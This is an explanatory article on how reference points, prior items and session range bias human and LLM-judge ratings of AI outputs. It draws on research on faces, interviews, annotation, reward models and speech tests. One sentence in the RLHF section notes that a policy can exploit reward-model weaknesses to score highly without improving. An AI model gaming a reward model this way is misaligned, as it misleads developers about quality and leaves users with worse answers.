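# Reference points and contrast effects in human ratings of AI outputs

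## How AI outputs are rated and what a reference point does to a rating

AI developers rely on human raters to score what their systems produce, such as chatbot answers, images and synthetic speech. They use these scores to train the next version of a system and to compare it with its rivals. In the psychology of judgment, a reference point is the level against which a person judges something. A room at 18 degrees feels warm to someone coming in from the snow and cool to someone leaving a sauna. If people judge AI outputs in the same way, an output's score depends partly on what the rater saw or expected beforehand, and the usual methods of training on such scores don't account for this.

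### Rating formats and their uses

In an absolute rating, the rater scores one output by itself. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes a typical five-point scale, on which 5 means correct, clear and notably helpful, 3 means acceptable "but nothing special", and 1 means incorrect or unhelpful. Speech synthesis researchers also use a 1-to-5 scale, and call the average over listeners the mean opinion score (MOS). The labels on such scales leave much to the rater's judgment. For example, "nothing special" implies a comparison with whatever the rater considers ordinary.

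A thumbs up or down is an absolute rating with only two values. Many chat applications put the buttons under each answer, so the raters are ordinary users, and each of them decides how good an answer must be to get a thumbs up.

In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two outputs for the same prompt and picks one. Arena, a public website where visitors compare chatbots, has also offered a button for ties, and other interfaces use a graded scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Lambert notes that developers have often reduced these graded ratings to a win or loss before training. He also points out that the winning output may not be good, since both may be wrong.

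*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) summarises the known weaknesses of both formats: absolute scores lack a comparison and can be poorly calibrated between raters, while pairwise choices scale poorly and can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. The two formats also mix in practice. Lambert describes a simple way of turning ratings into comparisons, which is to pair the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. The result looks like a pairwise judgment, although nobody compared the two answers. If a rater scored them on different days and alongside different answers, the pair also reflects those differences.

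The stored judgments, whatever their format, are called preference data. Developers use them to train reward models, which predict how people would judge an output, and to decide whether a new version of a system is better than the old one. Arena uses its visitors' votes to rank systems in public. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that training and arena-style ranking share a paired-comparison structure. An error in how raters judge can therefore affect both a system's training and its place in the rankings.

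### From comparisons to a reward model

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each output has a score r, and the chance that a rater prefers output A to output B is a logistic function of the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If the scores are equal, the chance that a rater prefers A to B is 50%. It rises to about 73% if A leads by 1 point and about 88% if A leads by 2. Adding the same constant to every score does not change these probabilities, so scores of 3 and 1 give the same result as scores of 103 and 101. Comparisons therefore determine only the differences between scores, as Liu and colleagues explain, and developers have to set the zero of the scale by convention.

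To build a reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace its final output layer with one that produces a single number. For each stored comparison, the reward model scores the answer the rater chose and the one they rejected, and the formula turns the difference between the scores into a probability that the rater would choose as they did. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. It is about 0.13 when the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and about 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to reduce the average loss.

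The fitted reward model then scores outputs in place of the raters, and it can score far more than they could. The policy, which is the model being trained, generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, because a policy that drifts too far can exploit the reward model's weaknesses and get high scores for answers that are no better. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

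Developers often repeat training on human ratings over several rounds. In each round, as *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes it, the latest policy produces pairs of answers, raters label them, and the developer retrains the reward model and optimises the policy again. The developer also chooses in each round whether to drop the older labels, keep them all or keep a sample.

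Developers collect fresh labels because a reward model is unreliable on kinds of answers it was not trained on. For *Llama 2* (2023), a family of language models, Meta collected annotations in weekly batches and considered new preference data from the latest model important before each new round of tuning. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) had proposed a similar scheme, in which developers add new comparisons to the existing data and retrain on the mixture. The aim was to gather more labels among answers that already scored well. If such a scheme works, raters in the fifth round see better answers than raters in the first round did. The quality they are used to may well rise as the model improves, in which case a developer who pools the rounds is mixing labels that people made against different reference points.

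### The fixed-standard assumption

None of this does any harm if raters apply the same standard to every item, and the usual methods assume they do. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the conditions behind the Bradley–Terry model: preferences are transitive, each output has a single score that determines them, only the difference between two scores matters, and judgments are independent across pairs, with no annotator effects. The last condition fails if a rater's tenth judgment depends on the first nine. The guide adds that real data often violate these conditions.

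Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe the assumption more broadly in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They say RLHF assumes that each person has a preference about a response, that the annotation task captures it, and that aggregation recovers the true signal when people disagree. They think this is a reasonable approximation when raters share an understanding of what they are judging, hold stable views and use an interface that does not distort those views. They grant that many tasks with clear differences in quality plausibly meet these conditions. Lambert adds that the mathematics of reinforcement learning developed around rewards that are stable functions of a situation and an action, whereas human preferences drift with experience, including the experience of labelling many examples in a row.

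Wolf and colleagues use one large reward model in place of human labellers in their simulations. It supplies every label in every round, so the rating standard stays fixed. People differ from this model to an unknown degree. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) suggests treating human judgments as survey measurements, which reflect the interface as well as the person.

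### A model of a reference-dependent rating

A simple equation makes the alternative precise:

y = a + q − wR

Here y is the rating, and q is the latent quality, which is how good the output is by a standard that does not change with context. Nobody observes q directly. R is the reference point, on the same scale as q. The reference weight w is the share of the reference point that the rater subtracts, and a is a constant that places the ratings on the response scale. The fixed-standard assumption is that w = 0. When w = 1, the judgment is fully relative, and the rating depends only on how far the output is above or below the reference point.

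Suppose an output has quality 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. One rater sees it after a run of outputs with an average quality of 3, and another sees it after a run with an average of 7. Each rater's reference point, R, is the average of the run they saw. For each value of w, let a be the value that makes the rating 5 when quality and R are both 5.

| Reference weight w | Constant a | Rating after outputs averaging 3 | Rating after outputs averaging 7 |
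|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 1 | 5 | 7 | 3 |

The output is the same in every cell. The two ratings differ by w times the gap between the two reference points, which comes to 0, 2 and 4 points for any choice of a.

Gaps of this size can reverse an ordering. With w = 0.5, a slightly better output, of quality 6, gets 2.5 + 6 − 3.5 = 5 after the strong run, while the output of quality 5 got a 6 after the weak run. The worse output gets the higher rating whenever its reference point is lower and w times the difference in reference points exceeds the difference in quality. The reference point can also flip a thumbs rating. A rater with w = 0.5 who clicks "up" for anything that feels like a 5 or more approves the quality-5 output after the weak run and rejects it after the strong one.

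A positive w produces a contrast effect, a shift in the rating away from the reference point, so an output looks worse after a good one. A negative w produces an assimilation effect, a shift toward the reference point, so an output looks better after a good one. With w = −0.5, and a chosen by the same rule, the quality-5 output gets a 4 after the weak run and a 6 after the strong run. Both effects can occur in the same rater, and if they are equally strong on the same rating, the measured w is zero even though the rater's standard is not fixed.

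The equation is deliberately simplified. It leaves out random error and gives shortfalls from the reference point the same weight as equal gains above it, whereas prospect theory gives losses more weight. The term q is also an idealisation. Quality is easy to define for a sum or a working piece of code, but it is less clear that any context-free standard exists for Lambert's example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often form a preference on the spot when a question is unfamiliar or value-laden. In such cases, q is best read as a rater's average judgment across many contexts.

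### What a shifted rating can mean

A rater might give the quality-5 output a 4 after a run of strong outputs. The equation describes this shift but not its cause, and there are at least three plausible explanations.

A rater may give an output a 4 instead of a 5 after a run of strong answers for several reasons. The rater may perceive the output differently, as when a plain answer seems flat after several vivid ones. Or the rater may perceive it the same way but use the scale differently. After seeing answers that deserve a 9, they may keep the upper numbers for those and give a 4 to what they would previously have given a 5. Or the rater's preference may have changed. If the earlier answers all cited their sources, the rater may have learned to want sources, and would still want them tomorrow without seeing another run of strong answers first.

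Researchers in other fields have long had to separate these explanations. Lynch, Chakravarti and Mitra (1991) ask in the subtitle of *Contrast Effects in Consumer Judgments* whether the changes lie in mental representations or in the anchoring of rating scales, which are the first two explanations. Health researchers call a closely related problem response shift. Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, define it as any observed change that a change in the thing being measured does not fully explain. In one of their examples, a patient rates chronic back pain at 5 out of 10, then suffers renal colic, and afterwards rates the same back pain at 3. The back pain is as bad as before, but the patient has a new idea of what 10 means. They call this recalibration and distinguish it from reprioritization, where the parts of a good life change in importance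 to the patient, and from reconceptualization, where the patient comes to understand the concept differently. Recalibration corresponds to a change in the use of the scale, while the other two are closer to a change of preference.

For training, why ratings shift matters more than how much they shift. The easiest shift to correct is a change in how raters use the scale. If it moves every score in a session by the same amount, the outputs keep their order within that session, and a developer who can estimate the amount can undo the shift. But if the developer compares uncorrected scores across sessions, a reward model will learn that outputs from strong sessions are worse than they are.

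If a reference point changes how raters perceive an output, a single numerical correction may not remove the effect, because its size and direction can vary between outputs. A plain answer can seem curt after effusive ones and friendly after brusque ones, while a recipe or a table hardly changes at all. Another problem is that users will mostly see the answer outside the rating session, next to other things or on its own, so a policy trained on the session's ratings is fitted to a situation its users are not in.

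If a rater's preference itself has changed, correcting the rating would be a mistake, because the new score accurately reflects what the person now wants. There is still the question of whose standard the system should follow, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) helps answer it by distinguishing three roles annotators may have. They may extend the designers' own judgment to new cases, supply evidence about facts (including what a community believes or prefers), or have the authority, as representatives of the wider population, to settle how the system behaves. If their role is to extend the designers' judgment, a rater whose taste has moved away from the designers' is applying the wrong standard, and the designers may overrule the label. If their role is to supply evidence, their new taste is irrelevant to whether an answer is true, but it may be just the evidence the developer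 needs about what the public wants. If they have authority, the changed preference counts as a decision, at least if the people they represent have changed in the same way. Raters whose taste has shifted only because they labelled two thousand chatbot answers in a month have a weaker claim to speak for anyone else.

The most immediate candidate for R is the output the rater judged just before. A rater may also use the spread of quality across the session, or something they were given at the start, such as a scored sample answer or a description of the system as "advanced". People who use one system for months may judge it against its own earlier behaviour, so an answer they would once have admired now seems like a lapse.

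## The influence of the item rated just before

A rater who has just scored an excellent answer may hold the next one to a higher standard, which lowers its score. The rater may also keep clicking near the top of the scale, which raises the next score. Researchers have found both effects in people who rate faces, interview job candidates or label short texts, and which effect is stronger varies by task.

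### Adaptation-level theory

The American psychologist Harry Helson developed the classic account of a moving reference point in the 1940s. People in his experiments lifted weights and called each one light or heavy, and a given weight felt lighter to those who had been lifting heavier ones. Helson proposed that people judge a stimulus by its distance from a neutral point, which he called the adaptation level. This level is a weighted average of the stimuli a person is judging, the background they appear against, and the lasting effects of earlier experience. Helson averaged logarithms because the senses respond more to ratios than to differences.

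In the equation y = a + q − wR, the adaptation level takes the place of R. The simplest way to make it move is to update it after each item:

new R = (1 − λ) × old R + λ × quality of the item just judged

λ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how quickly the reference point R follows recent items. Suppose R is 4, and λ and w are both 0.5. An output of quality 8 raises R to 6, so the next output is rated 1 point lower than it would have been with R at 4. If an output of quality 4 comes in between, R falls back to 5 and the later output is rated only half a point lower.

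In this account, a better previous item always raises R, so the theory predicts only contrast when w is positive. The theory also leaves out the rater's score for the previous item, which matters.

### The previous item and the previous rating

Suppose a rater gives an excellent answer an 8. The rater has now seen an excellent answer and has also chosen the number 8, and either could affect the next rating. People may take their last number as a starting point and adjust too little from it, or they may repeat it when they are unsure. Since good items usually get high ratings, the two influences tend to occur together. Researchers try to separate them with a regression:

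y(t) = b0 + b1·q(t) + b2·q(t−1) + b3·y(t−1) + error

Here t is the current item and t−1 is the item before it. The coefficient b2 is estimated from cases where the rater gave the same score to previous items of different quality, and a negative b2 means contrast with the previous item. The coefficient b3 is estimated from cases where the previous items were equally good but the rater scored them differently, and a positive b3 means assimilation to the previous rating.

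Many of these studies use photographs of faces. Attractiveness has no objective value, so the researchers ask a separate group to rate the faces in random orders and use each face's average rating, called its baseline, as q. Kramer and Jones review the earlier work in *Sequential Effects in Facial Attractiveness Judgments Using Cross-Classified Models*. Pegors and colleagues (2015), with 30 participants, found that ratings moved toward the previous rating and away from the previous face's baseline. Ratings still moved toward the previous rating when participants had rated the darkness of the previous face's hair instead of its attractiveness. Huang and colleagues found the same two effects for faces and ringtones in *Sequential biases on subjective judgments* (2018). In their first experiment, b3 was 0.213 and b2 was −0.226.

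Kramer and Jones then ran five experiments of their own, each with 35 to 41 students who rated the same 100 faces from 0 to 9. They varied which other faces stayed on the screen. In the fifth, they also arranged the scale in a circle around the face so that every answer took the same effort. They fitted the regression with both terms, then with the previous face's baseline as the only predictor.

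| Experiment | Faces on screen | Previous rating (b3) | Previous baseline (b2) | Previous baseline alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current | 0.23 | −0.14 | 0.03 |
| 2 | Current and previous | 0.24 | −0.13 | 0.07 |
| 3 | Previous, current and next | 0.16 | −0.04 | 0.11 |
| 4 | All 100 | 0.26 | −0.14 | 0.11 |
| 5 | Current, circular scale | 0.26 | −0.17 | 0.05 |

The contrast in the fourth column disappears or reverses in the last column. Kramer and Jones attribute this to multicollinearity, because the previous face's baseline and its rating correlate at nearly 0.6. They argue that a regression can't reliably separate the effects of two such similar predictors. They call the combined effects "uninterpretable", and found the same problem when they reanalysed Huang and colleagues' data.

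The change of sign is not conclusive, though, because two real and opposing influences would also produce it. In the first experiment, a face one point more attractive got a rating 0.87 points higher, which in turn raised the next face's rating by 0.23 × 0.87 = 0.20 points. Subtracting the contrast of 0.14 leaves 0.06, close to the 0.03 that Kramer and Jones measured with the baseline alone.

A more serious doubt is that slow drift in a rater's generosity could produce both coefficients without any influence from the previous face. If a rater is half a point more generous than usual for a few minutes, a high rating for a plain face is a sign of that generosity, which is likely to last into the next rating. The regression would then show a positive b3 and a negative b2, with the size of b2 equal to b3 times the effect of a face's baseline on its own rating. For Huang and colleagues' experiment,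 where that effect was 1.094, drift alone predicts a b2 of −0.233, and they found −0.226. For Kramer and Jones's first experiment, it predicts −0.20, and they found −0.14. In the equation, the constant a would be changing, and R might not be involved.

The cleanest way to test whether the previous picture affects a rating by itself is to have people see that picture without rating it. Kramer and Jones cite two studies that did this. In one, people rated only every other face, and in the other, they saw two artistic photographs and rated only the second. In both, ratings moved toward the value of the unrated picture. So seeing an attractive image can raise the next rating even without a previous response, the opposite of what adaptation-level theory predicts. Repeated hand movements do not explain the assimilation either, since it persisted with the circular scale and also appeared in *Face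 familiarity promotes stable identity recognition*, where participants adjusted a continuous bar with no numbers on it. For quick ratings of faces, then, there is good evidence for assimilation but only weak evidence for a simultaneous contrast.

### Interviews and online reviews

Contrast is much clearer in job and scholarship interviews. *Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments* (Radbruch and Schiprowski, 2024) analyses 29,466 interviews for a German study grant and 8,423 at a consulting company. Grant evaluators saw twelve candidates over two days and rated each from 1 to 10, with 8 or more counting as a vote to admit. The company's evaluators typically saw three a day. The order of candidates was close to random in both settings, so a strong candidate was no more likely than a weak one to follow another strong candidate.

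Two other people, who had seen different sets of candidates, also assessed each candidate. Radbruch and Schiprowski used these assessments as an independent measure of quality. Candidates got lower ratings when the person before them was better by this measure. The previous candidate's quality had about 25% as much influence on a rating as the candidate's own quality in the grant interviews, and about 45% as much in the hiring interviews. If R is simply the quality of the previous candidate, these ratios are direct estimates of w, roughly 0.25 and 0.45, because the same imperfect measure of quality weakens both effects.

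The same effect appeared in the votes. A candidate who followed a "yes" was about 6 percentage points less likely to get a "yes" in the grant process, where the average chance was 37%, and about 13 points less likely in the hiring process, where it was 31%. These are relative falls of about 15% and 40%. The effect also appeared in the final decisions, although each depended on three assessments. One more "yes" for a preceding candidate cut the chance of admission or a job offer by around 20%.

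The influence of the previous candidate faded as evaluators saw more people. In the grant interviews, it fell from about 10 points in the second and third slots to about 3 points in the last three. This largely explains why the average effect was bigger at the consulting company, where there were only three slots. A gap of an hour or more between interviews cut the effect by about half, and a night's sleep almost removed it. Neither training nor experience from previous workshops made a difference. Evaluators seem to build up a standard over the day and then start again the next time, so veteran raters may not be immune.

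Radbruch and Schiprowski explain these patterns with memory. In their model, an evaluator compares each candidate with a norm made up of the earlier candidates who come to mind, and recent or similar candidates come to mind most easily. The norm is a version of Helson's adaptation level in which the weights depend on similarity as well as time. Consistent with this model, the contrast was stronger when two successive candidates had more in common, such as gender and field of study. The face studies suggest the opposite relationship. Kramer, Jones and Sharma (2013), in *Sequential Effects in Judgements of Attractiveness*, summarise earlier findings in which similar successive items lead to assimilation and dissimilar ones can lead to contrast. Similarity may increase the previous item's influence without determining whether the result is contrast or assimilation.

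Online reviews also tend to show contrast. In more than 2.2 million Yelp ratings of businesses and 4.2 million Amazon ratings of films and television, reviewers' scores shift away from their earlier scores, and this shift fades over several reviews. But reviewers choose what to buy and when to write about it. Someone who has just had a superb meal may try a cheaper restaurant next and rate it lower because the food is worse. The interviews are better evidence of a causal effect because their order was nearly random.

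### Gambler's fallacy, quotas and fatigue

The gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that a run of one outcome makes the other more likely, could also make votes alternate too often, even if evaluators don't compare candidates with each other. An evaluator who thinks a third of candidates deserve a "yes" may expect a "no" after just saying "yes". Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) offered this explanation for alternating decisions by asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires, though they did not rule out contrast effects.

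The interview data count against a simple version of the fallacy. Evaluators score several qualities separately, and a candidate's strength in one quality affects the next candidate's score for that quality more than it affects the next candidate's other scores. A belief about how often "yes" votes should occur would not explain this. Radbruch and Schiprowski grant that more complicated versions could explain some of their results, but not easily all of them.

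A quota would also make votes alternate, since each "yes" uses up a place. Neither organisation set a quota for a workshop or an interview day. Evaluators might still have had a private target, which could help explain why the average quality of all the other candidates mattered, including those who came later. But under a target, every other candidate should matter about equally, and in the grant interviews the candidate immediately before mattered about three times as much as the average other candidate.

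Fatigue is easier to dismiss as an explanation. A tired evaluator might become harsher or more careless in later slots, but candidates came in near-random order, so tiredness was largely unrelated to the quality of the previous candidate. The effect also weakened over the sequence, as evaluators were presumably getting more tired.

Ratings can also drift with practice, whatever the previous item was. O'Connor and Cheema's *Do Evaluations Rise With Experience?* (2018) found that judges on a television dance competition gave higher scores over 20 seasons, and that university professors gave higher grades when they taught the same course again. These increases could reflect better dancing and better teaching, but ratings also rose in an experiment where people rated short stories in random order over two weeks. The proposed explanation is fluency, meaning that judging gets easier with practice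 and people mistake that ease for quality in what they are judging.

In the equation, practice raises a but does not change w. If the same people rate a new model each month, their scores may rise even if the models do not improve, and AI developers could mistake this for progress.

### Labels for text and translations

People who label text for AI developers work in conditions more like the face experiments than the interviews. They see dozens of short items in a row, often on a crowdsourcing website, and decide quickly. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for carryover in several existing datasets of this kind. They predicted each label from the worker's previous label, while controlling for an expert's label of the current item or, for translations, its average score from many workers.

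In two of the datasets, workers chose between two answers. In one they judged whether a second sentence follows from the first, and in the other which of two events happened earlier. Both datasets showed negative carryover. Among workers who agreed with the experts at least 60% of the time, giving an answer lowered the odds of giving the same answer next by about 16% in the first task and 43% in the second. Contrast could be the cause, but the gambler's fallacy seems at least as likely, because no item in these tasks is "better" than another.

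The third dataset consists of ratings of AI outputs. Workers used a 100-point slider to score how well machine translations from Spanish preserved the meaning of a reference translation, 100 items at a time. Here the carryover was positive. With one worker per translation, translations that followed a highly rated one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a poorly rated one. Mathur and colleagues consider this gap large enough to change the ranking of translation systems.

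The effect was smaller among reliable workers, whose coefficient on the previous score was 0.03, compared with 0.19 for workers who failed the quality checks. Among the reliable workers, the coefficient also fell by about two thirds between the first and last third of the session, perhaps because they were still getting used to the scale at the start. The decline could therefore reflect drift in how they used the scale as well as a pull from the previous translation.

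Averaging over more workers helped little. With 15 workers per translation, the gap was still 0.12, because all of them had seen the items in the same order and shared the same error. Giving each worker a separate random order turns the shared error into noise that averages out. The bias probably didn't distort system averages over many sentences, since the systems appeared in random order. But the scores of individual translations stayed biased, and developers use those scores to train automatic metrics and reward models.

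Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, studied the effect of an item's position in the session instead of the effect of the previous item. They had 908 people label tweets as hateful or offensive in batches of 50. People were about 2.8 percentage points less likely to label the fiftieth tweet "hateful" than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to label it "offensive". They suggest fatigue or boredom as the reason. The same decline would appear if raters grew more lenient, as O'Connor and Cheema describe, or became used to offensive tweets. The data can't separate these explanations, because each tweet had the same position for all 15 people who labelled it.

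Some annotators notice the influence of earlier items themselves. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), annotators rated 1,000 texts from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective). One of them said in an interview that after several subjective texts in a row, they may have started looking for signs of objectivity and so rated the next texts as more objective. This describes a contrast effect, but it is one person's recollection, and the study did not measure the effect. When two annotators rated 250 of the texts again four months later, their new scores correlated with their old ones at only 0.58 and 0.42. Most of these were texts annotators had disagreed about, so the correlations are lower than they would be for typical texts, and a different order of texts is only one possible reason for the changes.

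An earlier item can also give the rater useful context. In *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering on Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations* (Jaiswal, Aldeneh and colleagues, 2019), workers labeled the emotion in clips from spoken monologues, either in random order or in the order the speaker said them. The labels from the original order were closer to the speakers' own reports of how they felt. Similarly, someone rating the fifth reply in a chatbot conversation ought to take the first four into account, but their rating should not be influenced by an unrelated answer to somebody else's question.

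The direction of the effect is hard to predict for chatbot answers. The translation scores suggest assimilation, but chatbot answers are longer and take more thought, which makes rating them a little more like interviewing. The response format does not determine the direction. Two-way choices gave negative carryover in Mathur and colleagues' data, but in *Love at second sight*, where 16 participants judged faces attractive or not, an attractive face made the next one more likely to be judged attractive. Yelp's star ratings lean toward contrast, while ratings on the translation slider lean toward assimilation. A developer who assumed a positive w and corrected for it could make the ratings worse.

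### Language models as judges

Developers increasingly use language models instead of people to judge outputs, and often put many items into one conversation to save money. The model's earlier verdicts are then part of its input when it judges the next item. Temkit (2026) tested how this affects 12 models in *AMEL* ("accumulated message effects on LLM judgments"), using 84,088 calls. The models answered yes-or-no questions about whether code was ready for use, whether a comment was appropriate and whether a meal was healthy. Each item appeared either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier questions and answers. The answers in each history were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or balanced between the two.

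The main result is an average shift of 0.17 standard deviations (d = −0.17). The paper's own scoring formula contradicts its description of this shift as assimilation, a pull toward the earlier verdicts. After mostly-"no" histories, the score is the change in the share of "no" answers compared with a fresh conversation, so a positive score would mean that the model conformed. The average was −0.113, meaning that models said "no" about 11 percentage points less often. After mostly-"yes" histories, the score tracks "yes" answers, which rose by about 5 points. After balanced histories, the score tracks "no" answers, which fell by about 10 points.

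Every kind of history made approval more likely than a fresh conversation did. Approval rose about 6 points more after a run of rejections than after a run of approvals, which is a contrast effect. In an example from an appendix, GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, rejected five borderline comments on all ten attempts in a fresh conversation but approved them on all ten after a mostly negative history. The headline figure averages over all three kinds of history, so it is a poor measure of either contrast or assimilation.

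Other results do not depend on the direction. The shift was more than twice as large on items where the model was uncertain (d = −0.36) as on items where it always gave the same answer in a fresh conversation (d = −0.15). Five earlier turns had about the same effect as fifty.

Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, found more direct evidence of contrast. Three models, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, each accepted or rejected the same 30 research proposals in 200 shuffled batches. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance. Up to about 3.4 points of this gap could arise without any carryover, because a good proposal that has just been judged can't appear again in the same batch. But in a statistical model that accounts for the quality of each proposal, all three judges were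 still less likely to accept a proposal after an acceptance.

These judges behave more like the interviewers than like people rating faces. Gemini's raw gap of 6.4 points is close to the 6 points in the grant interviews. The causes may differ. Neither experiment separates the effect of the previous item from the effect of the previous verdict. In Temkit's histories the earlier verdicts were correct, so a run of rejections was also a run of bad items.

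An interviewer's contrast effect fades after a break, but a language model can still read every earlier verdict in the conversation, so time seems to affect it differently. When Temkit placed five mostly negative turns at the start, at the end or throughout a 50-turn history, two models shifted by about the same amount each time. In Li and Ding's study, only the immediately preceding verdict had a clear effect on Gemini, while Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 reacted to each of the last three. Unlike with a human rater, a developer can avoid these effects by starting a fresh conversation for every item, though this costs more.

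## The range of quality a rater sees in one session

After fifty outputs, a rater has some idea of how good the best and worst of them were, and may score the fifty-first by where it falls between the two. If so, a developer could lower a decent output's score by removing the bad outputs from the session.

### Range-frequency theory

Allen Parducci, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed the main theory of this effect in the 1960s. In *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, he describes each rating as a compromise between two quantities. One is the item's position in the range from the worst item in the session to the best. The other is its percentile rank, the share of the other items that it beats.

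judgment = c × position in the range + (1 − c) × percentile rank

position in the range = (quality − lowest quality) / (highest quality − lowest quality)

percentile rank = number of worse items / (number of items − 1)

The weight c and the judgment both lie between 0 and 1. The rater then converts the judgment to the response scale. On a 1-to-5 scale, a judgment of 0 becomes a 1, 0.5 becomes a 3, and 1 becomes a 5.

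Suppose a rater with c = 0.5 hears five speech systems of quality 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7. The system of quality 5 is two thirds of the way up the range, and it beats two of the other four systems, so its percentile rank is 0.5. The rater's judgment of it is the average of 0.67 and 0.5, which is 0.58, or about 3.3 on the response scale. If the developer removes the two worst systems, the system of quality 5 becomes the worst. Its position and rank are both 0, and the rater gives it a 1.

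| Quality | Rating among all five systems | Rating without the two worst |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.3 | 1 |
| 6 | 4.2 | 3 |
| 7 | 5 | 5 |

The best system keeps its 5, while the other two fall and the gaps between the systems grow. The equation y = a + q − wR gives a different pattern if R is the average quality in the session. Removing the two worst systems raises that average from 4.2 to 6, so with w = 0.5, every remaining system loses 0.9 points and the gaps stay the same. A developer could undo that shift by adding a constant to every score, but would also have to shrink the gaps to undo a change of range.

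Parducci tested the theory with small amounts of money. On each turn, participants picked a card, won the sum on it and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 7. One group won between 1 and 21 cents a turn, usually near the top of that range. The other group won between 7 and 27 cents, usually near the bottom. Both groups won 14 cents on average, but the first group's average rating was 4.5 and the second's was 3.4. If people had compared each win with their average win, the two groups would have been equally satisfied overall. The theory predicts average ratings of 4.5 and 3.5 when c is 0.5.

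It also predicts that a better set of prizes can make people less satisfied. If the experimenter replaced half of the first group's 21-cent prizes with 30-cent prizes, the participants would win more money, but their average rating would fall to 4.0 because every smaller prize would be lower in the range. By the same reasoning, adding a few outstanding outputs to a session could lower the average rating.

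Not everyone rates in this way. Tripp and Brown (2016), in *Being paid relatively well most of the time*, ran a similar experiment with 40 students and fitted several formulas to each student's ratings. Of the 37 students whose data they used, range-frequency theory was the best fit for 21, a formula with only the range for 8, and a formula with only the rank for 8. When they compared range-frequency theory only with a formula based on the average payment, the latter was the better fit for 16 of the 37. A single reference point therefore describes many people reasonably well, although it misses something about the majority. These students had also seen a chart of all the payments beforehand, whereas someone rating AI outputs usually has to learn the range while rating.

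Rank can matter even when the best and worst items stay the same. In *Do Student Evaluations of University Reflect Inaccurate Beliefs or Actual Experience?*, Brown, Wood and colleagues (2014) showed students lists of waiting times for feedback on their work and asked how satisfied they would be with each wait. Two of the lists ran from 9 to 63 days and had the same average. A wait of 23 days was the second shortest in one list and the fifth shortest in the other, and students were happier with it when it was the second shortest. Brown and colleagues argue that a suitably extended theory based only on rank could also explain the apparent effects of range. Whether or not range has its own effect, a developer can change an output's rating by changing how many better and worse outputs the rater sees with it.

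### Speech tests without the weaker systems

Speech researchers call the tendency to use the whole scale, however good or bad the samples are, range-equalising bias. *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* (Cooper and Yamagishi, 2023) is the best controlled test of it on AI outputs. It starts from an earlier listening test, described in *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?* (Cooper and Yamagishi, 2021). That test covered 187 "systems", some of which were recordings of real people. The others either turned text into speech or made one person's recorded speech sound like another person's. Each of 304 listeners heard one clip from every system and rated each clip from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good).

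For the new experiment, the researchers ranked the systems by their original scores and formed four groups from roughly the top 50%, 25%, 12% and 6%. They ran a separate test for each group, using the original recordings and 200 new listeners in all, each of whom took part in only one test. Tests with fewer systems included more clips per system, so every listener rated about 180 clips.

The table covers the top 11 systems, which appeared in every test. Only the last column also includes the other systems in each test.

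| Systems in the test | Ratings per system | Significantly different pairs among the top 11 | Rank correlation with the original scores of the top 11 | Largest drop from the original score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 187 (original) | 304 | 2 | | |
| 93 | 128 | 11 | 0.83 | 1.05 |
| 46 | 256 | 17 | 0.68 | 1.11 |
| 23 | 384 | 25 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| 11 | 384 | 25 | 0.31 | 1.28 |

The largest drop was for BC2011-G, an entry in the 2011 Blizzard Challenge, an annual speech synthesis contest. It scored 4.12 among the 187 systems and about 2.8 among the top 11. In general, the systems near the bottom of each test lost the most. Some of the best gained slightly, and the largest gain was 0.15 points, for the recordings of a professional audiobook reader. Listeners seem to have stretched the scale, as range-frequency theory predicts. If they had only compared each clip with the average, all the scores should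 have fallen together. Listeners in the original test never gave a 1 to any clip from the top 11 systems, but those in the narrowest test often did.

The listeners' native language may also have stretched the scale. The listeners in the original test were native speakers of Japanese, and those in the new tests were native speakers of English, who may notice flaws in synthetic English that other people miss. They would then give synthetic voices lower scores and human recordings higher ones.

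The two narrowest tests avoid this problem, since both used English speakers and collected 384 ratings per system. BC2011-G scored 0.89 points below its original score in the test with 23 systems and 1.28 below it in the test with 11, so it lost a further 0.39 points when twelve systems were removed. It came last both times, so its rank among the systems can't explain the further loss. But its clips varied in quality, and in the smaller test its better clips probably had fewer bad clips from other systems ranked below them. The range of quality therefore seems to matter, although 1.28 points probably overstates its effect and is the largest change among the eleven systems, not a typical one.

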